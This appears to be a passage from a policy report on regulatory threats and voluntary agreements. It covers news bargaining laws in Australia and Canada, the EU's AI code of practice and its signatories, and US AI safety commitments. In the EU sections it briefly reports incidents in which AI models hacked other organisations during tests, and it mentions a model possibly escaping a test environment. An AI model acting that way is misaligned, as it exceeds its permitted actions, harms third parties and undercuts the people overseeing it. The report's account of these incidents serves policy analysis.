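The concessions an authority makes to attract participants can reduce the benefit of an agreement. The UK government gave up most of the tax incentive to save energy. Participants in 33/50 received fewer inspections. Innes and Sam measured the programme's effect only on the 17 chemicals, so their results do not show whether fewer inspections led to more pollution of other kinds. An AI agreement could lose some of its benefit in the same way if an authority offers signatories less scrutiny of their models in return for a few specific safety measures.

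A separate law required companies to report their toxic releases whether or not they joined 33/50, so researchers could compare participants with companies that refused. An AI authority that collects safety information only from signatories could not make this comparison.

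## Field evidence from companies that could leave

Australia and Canada have both passed laws that push digital platforms to pay news publishers, and platforms responded by threatening to remove news or search. These laws are the closest test so far of a regulatory threat against companies that can withdraw. A platform can drop one service from one country within days and keep the rest of its business there, whereas a British factory could escape the energy levy only by closing or moving abroad.

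### Australia's threat of arbitration

Australia's parliament passed the News Media Bargaining Code in February 2021. The code required nothing of a platform until the Treasurer, Australia's finance minister, designated it, although Reuters' *Australian parliament passes news media bargaining code* (2021) described it as making payment compulsory for Google and Facebook (now Meta). A designated platform had to bargain with any registered news business that asked. If they could not agree on a price, arbitrators would choose between the two sides' final offers.

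This kind of arbitration punishes extreme offers. Suppose a publisher asks for 10, the platform offers 2, and the arbitrators think 7 is fair. If they choose the offer closer to 7, the platform pays 10. If it had offered 5, it would have paid 5. Both sides therefore have a reason to settle near the price they expect the arbitrators to favour.

Both companies threatened to leave before the code passed. In January 2021 Google said it might withdraw its search engine from Australia, but the next month it began signing deals with large publishers. On 18 February Facebook blocked news for Australian users, along with the pages of some health departments and emergency services. Within a week it agreed to restore news, after the government promised amendments. These required the Treasurer to consider a platform's existing deals before designating it and to give a month's notice. They also added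 mediation before arbitration.

The amendments gave platforms a way to avoid designation by signing deals, although the code did not define how many would be enough. Google and Meta then signed more than 30 agreements, and the Treasurer never designated either company. According to press reports cited by the Australian Treasury, the deals were worth about A$200 million to A$250 million a year, including about A$70 million from Meta. Confidentiality clauses prevented the Treasury from verifying these figures, but it had received no information suggesting they were wrong.

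Many of the deals came within months of the law, which suggests that the threat worked. Google had already started paying some publishers through a global programme, so it might have signed a few Australian deals anyway, probably for less money.

In March 2024 Meta announced that it would not renew its deals, which put roughly a third of the reported total at risk. The government could have designated Meta, but the code applied only to platforms that carried news. The Treasury explained that if Meta removed news, there would be nothing to negotiate or arbitrate over. Meta had already been blocking news in Canada for seven months, so the Australian government had good reason to believe it would do the same in Australia.

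### Google and Meta in Canada

Canada's Online News Act became law in June 2023. It applied to large platforms that made news available, and no minister had to designate them. A platform could obtain an exemption by reaching satisfactory agreements with publishers. Google and Meta both said they would remove news instead.

Meta carried out its threat in August 2023. Google kept negotiating and in November agreed to pay C$100 million a year, adjusted for inflation, in return for an exemption. Canadian officials had already estimated what each company would owe under draft regulations.

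| | Google | Meta |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Officials' estimate of annual payments | C$172 million | C$62 million |
| Response | Kept news | Removed news |
| Agreed annual payment | C$100 million | None |

The company that removed news faced a smaller bill than Google did. If both had valued carrying news equally, Google would have had the stronger reason to remove it.

Google probably valued news more because people use search engines to follow current events, and results without news links would be worse. Meta can fill a Facebook feed with other posts. It said news made up less than 3% of what users saw in their feeds worldwide. Early figures from Similarweb, a company that tracks internet use, showed that Canadians spent about as much time on Facebook after the block as before.

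Google's payment suggests that it expected removing news to cost it at least C$100 million a year. That cost could include damage to its reputation and relations with the government, as well as lost users. Meta's refusal is harder to interpret because a payment in Canada would have encouraged other countries to demand one. Meta might therefore have refused even if Canadian news was worth more to it than C$62 million.

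The fixed payment also gave Google certainty, because it could pay one organisation, now the Canadian Journalism Collective, instead of bargaining with publishers separately and risking arbitration. The government accepted much less than its officials had estimated, but if Google had also removed news, neither company would have paid anything.

Meta's block was still in place in November 2026. CityNews' *Minister says discussions with Meta 'confidential' following reports of possible deal* (2026) relays a Politico report, based on an unnamed official, that the two sides had come close to an agreement. Meta would have restored news, sought commercial deals with publishers and funded two positions at the Canadian Journalism Collective in return for an exemption from the Act. The proposal was part of wider trade negotiations with the United States, which Canada ended in August.

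Meta expects those negotiations to settle the matter. Its head of public policy in Canada told Politico in early November that the company hoped to restore news by the end of the year. Heer (2026), in *Meta Pressures Canadian Government to Modify or Lift Online News Act*, doubts that Meta will do so if it has to pay for links. He thinks the statement looks like a pressure tactic, and infers that Meta expects Canada to weaken the Act or, more likely, repeal it, as Canada repealed its digital services tax in 2025. Marc Miller, the minister responsible, has also been lukewarm about the law. According to howardalaw (2026), in *Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act*, he said that it and a related streaming law had not worked as quickly as the government had hoped.

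Bargaining therefore continues after three years of withdrawal, and Meta may get better terms than it would have in 2023. The reported proposal gives no value for the commercial deals, so the size of any improvement is unknown.

### Australia's charge on platforms that make no deals

Australia responded to Meta's withdrawal by changing what a platform would have to give up to avoid regulation. The government announced a News Bargaining Incentive in December 2024, and parliament passed it on 20 August 2026. It came into force on 27 August and applies from the 2025–26 financial year, according to the Australian Taxation Office's page *News bargaining incentive*.

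The law imposes a charge on large search and social media companies that do not make enough deals with news businesses. JWS's *Changes to Australia's news media bargaining laws* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the rate as 2.75% of digital advertising revenue in Australia. A company is covered if this revenue exceeds A$250 million a year and it has either a social media service with more than 5 million monthly users in Australia or a search service with more than 10 million. Google, Meta, TikTok and LinkedIn are expected to be covered.

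A company can reduce the charge by paying news businesses. Each dollar paid to a large news group reduces the charge by A$1.50, and each dollar paid to a small or medium one by A$2. The company must pay at least eight groups, and no group can account for more than a quarter of the charge. A company with A$1 billion in Australian advertising revenue has the following choices.

| Response | Cost before income tax |
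| --- | --- |
| Make no deals and carry news | A$27.5 million |
| Make no deals and remove news | A$27.5 million |
| Cover the charge through deals with large groups | A$18.3 million |
| Cover the charge through deals with small and medium groups | A$13.75 million |
| Leave the Australian market | All profit from Australia |

Removing news no longer saves a company any money. In the one-firm model's exit condition, the cost of leaving has risen from the value of news to the value of the company's whole Australian business. Leaving would make financial sense only if that business earned less profit than the charge. The law also includes rules meant to stop companies from rearranging their affairs to avoid the charge, and these cover schemes dating back to January 2025.

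The charge is also a more credible threat than designation was, because the government gains if it has to collect it. A platform that removed news under the old code left publishers with nothing, but under the new law the government distributes the charge to news businesses, mostly based on how many editorial staff they employ. ChannelNews' *Australia passes new law to make tech giants pay for news* reports government estimates that deals would bring the industry A$200 million to A$250 million a year, and that the charge would bring A$350 million to A$400 million if platforms made no deals. The article uses an earlier rate of 2.5%, so the second figure may now be higher.

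On these estimates, publishers would collectively receive more if the platforms refused to deal, but each publisher may still want a deal of its own. For example, a large publisher entitled to 10% of the money from the charge might sign a deal worth A$3 million. The charge would fall by A$4.5 million, costing that publisher A$0.45 million if the deal does not affect its percentage. It would gain A$2.55 million overall, while other recipients would lose A$4.05 million.

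Support from both major parties makes an early repeal less likely. The government made late changes to win the opposition Coalition's votes, according to The Nightly's *Major parties agree to Federal Government's proposed news bargaining incentive*, so a change of government would not necessarily remove the threat.

The start date limits what companies can gain by waiting. The 2025–26 charge depends on a company's revenue in the accounting year that ended during 2025–26. For a company that uses calendar years, that accounting year began in January 2025, more than a year and a half before the law passed. Segerson and Wu's retroactive tax works similarly. The Australian government had announced its plan just before that accounting year began, but companies did not yet know the final rate or conditions.

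### Early responses to the charge

In the first reported response, Google did the opposite of what the government wanted. It cancelled an agreement with an alliance of about two dozen small publishers, worth around A$3 million a year, according to HeadTopics' *Neues Mediengesetz* (2026), which cites the *Australian Financial Review*. Google said it still had agreements with 90 news companies but would sign no new ones, arguing that the law gave it no incentive to make commercial deals.

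This is puzzling, because A$3 million paid to small publishers could reduce the charge by A$6 million. Perhaps some of these publishers did not qualify, or Google's other agreements already offset most of the charge. Google may also expect the law to change, or may want to show other governments that such charges backfire. One cancelled agreement is not enough to show which of these explanations apply, and it is too early to tell whether the law will produce more deals than the old code did.

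Platforms can still ask the US government to put pressure on Australia. Fei Gao, a tax expert at the University of Sydney, said the platforms' options were to negotiate with publishers or lobby Washington (Kukolja, 2026, *Big tech companies will have to pay to publish Australian news content*). Gao also said that additional US tariffs on Australian exports were quite possible. The White House has accused Australia of extortion, and some Republicans have called for retaliation.

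Platforms cannot escape the charge by dropping news, which also gives opponents an argument against the law. In *Australia's Final News Bargaining Tax Revisions Fail to Address Fundamental Concerns* (2026), CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, objects that a platform owes the charge even if it carries no news, and so may gain nothing from journalism. It also argues that the law breaks Australia's free trade agreement with the United States, because companies can avoid the charge only by spending money on Australian businesses. CCIA has an obvious interest in the outcome, but a trade dispute could make the charge more expensive for Australia to keep. The credibility of the threat would then depend partly on how much Australia was willing to lose in exports.

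### Whether firms move to escape regulation

Google and Meta threatened to withdraw services, which is usually easier than moving offices or staff. Most of the evidence on relocation comes from environmental regulation. Dechezleprêtre and Sato (2017) reviewed it in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* and found that strict rules can have small negative effects on trade, jobs and plant location in the short run, especially in industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy. Transport costs, access to customers and the quality of local workers affect where firms invest much more than regulation does.

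Hanna (2010), in *US Environmental Regulation and FDI*, estimated that American air pollution rules led regulated multinational companies to increase their foreign assets by 5.3% and their foreign output by 9%. The shift was noticeable, but most of these companies' production did not move. Sato and Dechezleprêtre (2015) found that a 10% increase in the gap between two countries' industrial energy prices raised imports into the country with higher energy prices by only about 0.2%.

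Moves within a country are easier, and the effects can be larger. Greenstone (2002) compared American counties that had to apply stricter air pollution rules with counties that did not. Over 15 years, polluting industries in the stricter counties lost about 590,000 jobs relative to those elsewhere. Some of this gap probably comes from production that moved to, or grew in, less regulated counties, so the figure overstates the national loss.

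A company may threaten to move even when it would not. Making the threat is easy, but moving means abandoning buildings, losing staff and perhaps ending up further from customers. Governments often cannot tell which companies are serious, because the companies know more about their own costs. If a government compensates firms that might leave, even firms that intend to stay have a reason to claim they might go.

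The EU gave free permits in its carbon market to industries it considered likely to move production abroad. For *Industry Compensation under Relocation Risk* (2014), Martin, Muûls and colleagues interviewed managers to estimate how likely their firms were to move or cut production. They concluded that the rules gave firms far more compensation than the risk justified, and that a better distribution of the same permits could have reduced the expected job losses by more than half.

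Threats to relocate may still be credible even though few companies have moved. If a government believes a threat, it may weaken its rule, which removes the company's reason to leave. Legislators may also avoid passing the rules most likely to drive companies out. Studies of existing regulation would miss both effects. Threats to withdraw a service can work the same way. In Australia in 2021, Facebook's news block was brief partly because the government changed the law.

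### How far the comparison extends to AI

News was a small part of what the platforms offered, so Meta could remove it and still sell advertising to almost the same audience. An AI developer that withdrew its main model from a country would lose the revenue from that model, which would usually cost it more. But a developer might withhold only its newest model and keep selling older ones, which would be closer to Meta's position in Canada. The cost would then depend on how many customers switched to a competitor with a better model.

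The difference between Google and Meta suggests that a government's threat may not work equally well on every AI developer. A company that sells mainly to businesses in a country may have contracts and staff there that it would lose by withdrawing, while one that offers a free chatbot and earns little local revenue may have less to lose. Public statements don't reliably predict which companies would leave, since Google threatened to withdraw in both countries and stayed in both.

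Relocation studies are less useful for estimating how often AI developers would move. A factory is tied to machinery and transport links, while an AI company can serve customers from another country, though its researchers, computing capacity and investors may still be hard to move. Moving also would not exempt the company from a safety rule that applies to every model sold in a territory.

The larger difference is that a news agreement transfers money. If a platform refuses to pay publishers, the government can tax it and pay them itself. Charging an AI developer for refusing a safety agreement raises money but doesn't make the model safer. The government could spend the money on testing, but its testers might need access that only the developer can give. A developer might also choose to pay the charge because the precautions cost more, for example if they cost A$50 million and the charge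 is A$27.5 million.

When Meta removed news, Canadian publishers lost readers and received no payment. A government that mainly wants to keep a dangerous model away from its own residents loses much less when the developer withholds it, so it has less need than Australia had to prevent withdrawal.

A government that wants developers to stay could follow Australia and base the penalty for refusing on all of a developer's revenue in the country, so that the developer could not avoid it by withholding one model. This would make refusal more expensive for companies with large local sales. It would have little effect on a developer that had not yet entered the market, and might discourage it from doing so.

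## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI

The EU had already passed a binding law, the AI Act, when it asked AI developers to sign its code of practice. Since 2 August 2025, the Act has imposed duties on all providers, meaning companies that develop general-purpose models and place them on the EU market.

Every provider must document its model, explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, must also test them for weaknesses and misuse, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattack. These additional duties apply even to models released under an open licence, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

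The code, published in July 2025, turns the AI Act's duties into specific measures. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) describes it as non-binding guidelines that the Act called for. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) counts 40 measures in the final version, covering transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to providers of systemic-risk models.

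### What changes when a provider signs

The European Commission's questions and answers explain how the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose AI models, will treat companies that sign the code and those that don't. The figures for fines come from the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

| | Signatory | Provider outside the code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duties under the AI Act | All apply | All apply |
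| Showing compliance | Follows the code | Reports its own measures and explains why they are enough, for instance with a gap analysis |
| Focus of supervision | Whether the company keeps to the code | Whether the company's own measures satisfy the Act |
| Requests for information and model access | Fewer expected | Possibly more, throughout the model's life |
| Unfinished measures just after signing | AI Office assumes good faith | No such promise |
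| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | The same |
| Changing course | May withdraw at any time | May sign at any time |

A gap analysis compares a company's measures with those in the code, so a company that refuses to sign may still have to go through the code in detail and justify each difference.

The maximum fine is the same for signatories and non-signatories because it applies to breaches of the Act, not of the code. A company with a worldwide turnover of €100 billion could owe up to €3 billion whether or not it had signed. Signing may reduce the fine a little, since Article 101 of the Act requires the Commission to consider a provider's commitments under a code when it sets the amount.

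Fear of fines is therefore a good reason to obey the Act but a weak reason to sign the code. The main benefit of signing is a cheaper and more predictable way to comply. Suppose following the code would cost a provider €10 million a year. Using its own methods would cost €11 million, with €8 million for the methods themselves and €3 million for the gap analysis and extra requests, so it would sign. But if it thinks the Act requires much less than the code, it may expect its own methods to cost only €5 million. Not signing would then cost €8 million in total, so it would stay out. The Commission could change that decision by making more requests or by interpreting the Act more strictly.

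A company can also opt out of one chapter, but it then loses the easier way to show it meets the duties that chapter covers. The AI Office will review the code at least every two years and invite signatories to sign any updated text. Signatories can decline stricter terms, which limits how far the Commission can tighten the code once companies have joined.

### How providers shaped the text

Thirteen independent experts wrote the code over several drafts, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders. It counts as a negotiated agreement in the sense that providers influenced its terms, though they did not settle those terms alone with the Commission.

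Providers also had a reason to help finish the code. Under Article 56 of the Act, the Commission could write common rules itself if the experts did not complete a code by August 2025 or if the AI Office found the result inadequate. The threat applied to the whole industry, and the Commission could have carried it out without new legislation.

Andrews, in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, reports complaints from both sides about the final code. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, said that providers had won important concessions and so had no excuse not to uphold the code. He and several other members alleged that the Commission had allowed provisions on public transparency to be removed at the last minute, and that the final text was weaker on assessing and reducing risks. They also complained that most providers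 had reportedly received the full final draft, while the Parliament had not been consulted on the changes.

Industry groups still considered the code too strict. CCIA, the technology trade association that opposed Australia's news charge, acknowledged that the drafters had streamlined the safety measures but said that the code went beyond the Act. These complaints suggest that signing became less burdensome during the drafting, at least for safety, but they do not show how much the text changed, because each side had an interest in exaggerating what it had lost.

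The safety chapter kept several substantial requirements. A signatory must set criteria for deciding which risks are acceptable, describe its security measures and estimate when its models might exceed its highest risk tiers. It must also assign responsibility for managing risk within the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that this commitment divides the work into four roles: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance.

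An inspector could check whether a company has filled the four roles and given them staff, money and computing power. The same commitment also requires a "healthy risk culture", which would be harder to check. The Commission published its guidance on the roles in October 2026, more than a year after the first companies signed, because the wording needed clarification. Until then, companies could have signed the same text while expecting to do quite different things.

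### Who joined and who refused

The European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) gave 1 August 2025 as the date for publishing the first signatories' names. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Amazon signed the code.

In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, Google said it hoped the code would help Europeans get access to secure AI tools. It welcomed changes since the early drafts but worried that the rules could slow approvals or expose trade secrets. It promised to work with the AI Office to keep the code proportionate. Before Microsoft signed, its president, Brad Smith, said the company wanted to be supportive and welcomed the AI Office's direct engagement with industry, according to a Reuters report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

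Anthropic said that the code promoted transparency, safety and accountability, which the company had long supported. OpenAI presented its signature as part of making its models available to Europeans. A week before the final code appeared, the chief executive of Mistral, a French company, had joined other European business leaders in asking for a two-year pause in applying parts of the AI Act.

Google and Microsoft did not mention avoiding extra scrutiny, but a company has little reason to say publicly that it signed for that purpose. Their statements are better evidence that they expected to influence how the AI Office would apply the code.

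Meta objected to the code itself. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said the code created legal uncertainties and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Kroet, 2025). If he was right about the scope, Meta could comply with the law at a lower cost by staying out, as in the second case of the example above. His complaint about uncertainty is harder to reconcile with Meta's refusal to sign, because a non-signatory has to work out for itself what will satisfy the AI Office.

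xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. In The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), the company said it supported AI safety but called other requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an overreach. Its choice suggests that the safety commitments cost it less than the copyright ones, or that it valued being seen to support safety.

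No well-known Chinese developer has signed the code. DeepSeek and Alibaba, for example, were not on the list of signatories in September 2026. Arab48 reports that the Commission's first information requests also went to Chinese companies. These developers may see little benefit in signing if they earn little from European customers or doubt that the Commission could enforce a fine against them, but their public statements do not make clear whether this is why they have not signed.

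### Meta and the second code

Meta did sign a separate EU code in July 2026, on marking and labelling AI-generated content. *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026) says that this code, like the general-purpose one, is backed by binding duties, and that companies that refuse to sign may face greater scrutiny. In one part of the code, companies that make generative AI systems agree to add machine-readable marks to the output and provide tools for detecting it. In the other, companies that use these systems agree to label deepfakes and some published text. A company can sign either part alone.

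More than 180 organisations were on the first list of signatories to the code on AI-generated content, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*. The general-purpose code had 22 signatories at about the same time, including xAI. This difference is weak evidence of which code is more attractive, because far more companies make or use AI-generated content than develop general-purpose models.

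Meta's two decisions are more informative because they involve one company and one authority. Meta refused the general-purpose code in 2025 but later signed the code on labelling content, so it evidently did not object to every EU code. It may have found labelling content less burdensome than following the general-purpose code, but timing could also explain the difference. When Meta refused the first code, the Commission could not fine anyone under the general-purpose rules for another year, whereas enforcement was only days or weeks away when it signed the second.

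### Signatures as enforcement approached

The general-purpose code had fewer full signatories in September 2026 than in April, although the list should have grown before August if the approach of fines had pushed companies to join. A copy from April on the European Commission's website has 28 full signatories. By September, the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21, because eight small organisations were no longer on the list and one, AI Studio Delta, had joined. Both versions show xAI separately.

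The eight missing organisations include Lawise and Humane Technology. None is a leading model developer, and the Commission gives no reason for their absence. They may have withdrawn, or the Commission may have removed organisations that did not provide a general-purpose model.

No leading developer joined or left between the two versions. This is only weak evidence that the threat of enforcement does not lead developers to sign, because companies had known since 2024 when the Commission would gain its powers, and those that feared enforcement could have already signed in 2025. However, Meta and the Chinese developers still had not signed when the Commission gained those powers.

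### Whether companies had reason to believe the threat

For the first year, the Commission could not investigate providers, order changes or fine them. The AI Office instead planned to help companies comply, particularly those that had joined the code, according to EUbusiness. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The lack of formal powers mattered when EU officials wanted to examine Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that raised concerns about hacking. OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model of its own, while The Decoder reported that cooperation with Anthropic was more difficult. Anthropic also declined to meet members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, quotes a Commission spokesman saying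 the AI Office would ensure it got access, if needed, once its powers began in August.

Both companies had signed the code, so signing it does not explain why one was more helpful than the other. The code may not have required Anthropic to attend that meeting. But the spokesman evidently expected the new powers to achieve something that Anthropic's signature had not.

Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to models for evaluation and order providers to reduce risks. It can fine a provider just for refusing an information request, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models*. In extreme cases, it can restrict a model or have it withdrawn or recalled, a spokesman said in etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). A regulation in force since 10 August sets out the procedure, including how companies must give access to their models and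 how they can respond before a fine. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* provides the official text.

The AI Office has few people to use these powers. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that it had 145 staff, including 34 in the regulation and compliance team and 38 in the safety team. The Commission proposed adding 38 staff. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigns for enforcement, argued that the office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. That would strengthen the threat of enforcement for OpenAI or Meta and weaken it for smaller providers.

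Pressure from the United States gives companies another reason to doubt the Commission's enforcement. In 2025 American officials linked trade concessions to weaker EU digital rules. Kirkwood (2026), in *Reviewing European Antitrust Activity in 2025*, notes speculation that the Commission kept its April 2025 fines on Apple and Meta low to avoid a dispute with President Trump. The Commission later fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising business despite American threats. In July 2026 it announced another €890 million in fines on Google, and Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price".

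All these fines were for breaches of other laws, but they show that the Commission will sometimes punish American companies even when this risks retaliation. The risk may still affect how large the fines are or how quickly the Commission acts. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* report that the Commission's leaders had not yet decided whether to strengthen AI regulation, given the economic and geopolitical risks.

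### The first information requests

The Commission used its new powers within a month. In late August it sent requests for information to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The requests followed several incidents in which AI models had hacked other organisations. They were the first stage of enforcement and did not mean the companies had broken the law.

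Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. In the first, the Commission asked developers about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. It sent the second to companies that had not published adequately detailed summaries of their training content and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office. Those companies could now be fined for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

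The second set is the best evidence so far that avoiding the AI Office brings closer scrutiny. But the Commission chose the recipients because they had not published summaries or joined the talks, and it has not said how many had refused the code. Developers that signed also received requests. In October, Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories, had received requests about attacks by their models, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

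The Commission had a good reason to question these two signatories, so the requests do not show that it broke its promise to focus on adherence to the code. Researchers would need to compare how it treats signatories and non-signatories after similar incidents to test whether refusing to sign makes a difference. They cannot do this yet because the Commission has not published the full list of recipients of the requests.

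Enforcement continued in November, when the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, how they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter in which civil society groups, researchers and members of the European Parliament urged the EU to follow the requests with model evaluations and, where necessary, fines or removal from the market. Companies have therefore seen the Commission ask questions, but have less evidence of how it would respond to a serious breach.

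Meta also faces growing scrutiny unrelated to its refusal to sign the code. Amendments to the AI Act in July 2026 gave the Commission exclusive supervision of AI systems built into very large platforms, including Facebook and Instagram. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, reports that the Commission's powers include inspections and regular penalty payments. The powers also cover Google, which signed the code, so they do not make refusing worse than signing. In December the Commission accused Meta of breaching the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, by failing to protect users from scams, according to *Meta faces fines* (2026). Someone counting EU actions against Meta could mistake these for punishment for refusing the code.

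### Leaving the European market

The AI Act's duties apply to providers that offer models in the EU, so a provider could escape them only by withdrawing its models from that market. For a company that earns 20% of its turnover in the EU, the turnover lost in a year would be more than six times the largest single fine. Leaving would therefore be expensive, even though lost turnover is not the same as lost profit and the Commission could impose more than one fine.

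Withholding one model or feature costs much less, and companies have done this several times. The cases below are well known, but companies may have quietly decided against other launches.

| Product | What happened in the EU | Law involved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google's Bard chatbot | Arrived in July 2023, months after its US launch | Data protection |
| Meta AI assistant | Meta paused the launch in June 2024 and released a limited version in March 2025 | Data protection |
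| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Arrived in spring 2025, about five months after its US launch | Digital Markets Act, a competition law |
| Meta's multimodal Llama models | Licences for Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 excluded companies based in the EU | Data protection, according to Meta in 2024 |
| Anthropic's Fable and Mythos | Removed from public access in June 2026 | US export controls |

None of these cases shows a company withholding a product to avoid the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Most began before those duties applied. Ireland's data protection regulator questioned Google's plans for Bard and asked Meta to delay training AI on Europeans' posts. Apple said rules requiring its products to work with other companies' products could weaken users' privacy and security.

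The companies' explanations are not neutral evidence, because blaming a law can help a campaign to change it. When Meta withheld its Llama models, it also complained that European regulation in general was unpredictable, so the AI Act may have influenced later decisions even if the stated cause was data protection.

The American restrictions on Fable and Mythos affected customers well beyond Europe. White reports that in July, after the US government had decided to drop restrictions, members of the European Parliament questioned Anthropic about American control over access to advanced models. Anyone who measured the effect of EU regulation by counting the models missing from Europe would wrongly include such a case.

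The grace period for older models makes partial withdrawal easier. Until August 2027, a company could withhold a new model and keep selling one released before August 2025, without yet having to meet the Act's duties for either. A leading developer that did this would probably lose many customers, because models from before August 2025 are already far behind newer ones.

The Act may apply to some models that developers have not released. A Commission official said the rules do not apply during testing, but would apply if a model escaped from the test environment and affected the EU market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* notes that some legal experts think the Act covers only models already on the market, so the Commission's interpretation could lead to a court case.

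The Commission may also prefer that a company withhold a dangerous model rather than sell it. Virkkunen said that a company that considers its system very dangerous should not put it on the market. A threat to withhold that system would therefore give the company little leverage. But the Commission may want Europeans to have access to the company's safer models, and a threat to withhold those could still give it leverage.

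### Other reasons to sign

The most serious alternative explanation is that the signatories already did much of what the code requires. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks from their most advanced models. For a company with such a framework, the safety chapter may have required more documentation and some additional tests, but not a completely new way of working.

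*OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that in July 2026, just before enforcement began, OpenAI published an account of how its safety, security and transparency work matched the code. This fits the explanation, but OpenAI could have adopted some of those practices because of the code. Researchers would need to compare what each company did before the first drafts appeared in late 2024 with what it did after signing, and allow for changes that companies made because their models had become more dangerous.

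Existing safety practices don't fully explain which companies signed the code. Meta and xAI had also made the Seoul promise, and Meta refused the code five months after publishing a safety framework. xAI accepted only the safety chapter, which fits the explanation better. The two cases suggest that existing safety work makes signing easier, but that a company may still refuse because of copyright, legal uncertainty or other terms.

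Some companies also sign agreements that carry little threat. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral joined President Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety in November 2026 and promised to have mechanisms for shutting down their models. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that CeSIA, a French safety group, said the pledge lacked effective enforcement. All four companies had signed the EU code, so reputation or good relations with governments might have been enough for them to sign that too. But the Paris Call is probably much easier to follow than a code with 40 measures, so signing it does not show that they would have accepted the code without the AI Act.

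Signing also gives companies a say in what the code means in practice. Signatories belong to a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the code consistently. Google and Microsoft both emphasised their contact with the office when explaining their decisions. In September 2026 Google DeepMind and Anthropic were also pushing for industry-led safety standards in the EU, according to MLex's *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*. A company that expects to influence future rules may accept a code that costs slightly more than complying without it.

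These explanations are compatible with a credible threat. Because the AI Act applied to everyone, a company that signed was choosing between two ways of obeying the same law, whereas without the Act it could have done nothing. The threat of enforcement can therefore make the code attractive even if the extra scrutiny of non-signatories is mild and most signatories already had similar practices.

It is harder to tell whether the code has made models safer. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models hacked other organisations during tests after both companies had signed, but there might have been more or worse incidents without the code. Euronext reports that both companies told the Commission about the incidents before making them public. This may have helped the Commission respond, but the companies might have told it even without the code, because the AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents.

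Independent checks could help separate real changes from changes that exist only in documents. The November open letter points out that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. It asks the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results, which would let the AI Office compare what signatories and non-signatories actually do.

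## Voluntary AI agreements in the United States

Since 2023 the US federal government has asked AI developers to accept safety agreements that are not backed by a law like the EU's AI Act. Bargaining theory predicts that a developer that expects no regulation will accept only terms that demand very little of it, unless joining brings another benefit. The table lists the main federal arrangements, none of which sets a penalty for refusing.

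| Arrangement | Companies | Main terms | Law in prospect at the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White House commitments, 2023 | 16 by July 2024 | Eight promises on testing, security and public reporting | An executive order was on its way, but Congress had not agreed on a bill |
| Testing agreements, 2024 | OpenAI and Anthropic | Government testers get access to models | No federal bill was close to passing, but a California bill was |
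| Executive order, June 2026 | Any developer that chooses to take part | The government reviews a model for 30 days before its release | Several federal bills with poor prospects |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Internal controls, an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | Several federal bills, which the president and the Speaker of the House were in no hurry to pass |

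### The 2023 commitments

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to the Biden administration. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI made the same promises in September, and Apple did so in July 2024. The companies promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, reward outsiders who report flaws, and protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They also promised to mark AI-generated audio and images, publish what their models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

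These promises covered only future models. The July text applied to models more powerful than any yet released, and the September text applied to models more powerful than the signatory's best existing model. A company could therefore sign without changing anything it already sold.

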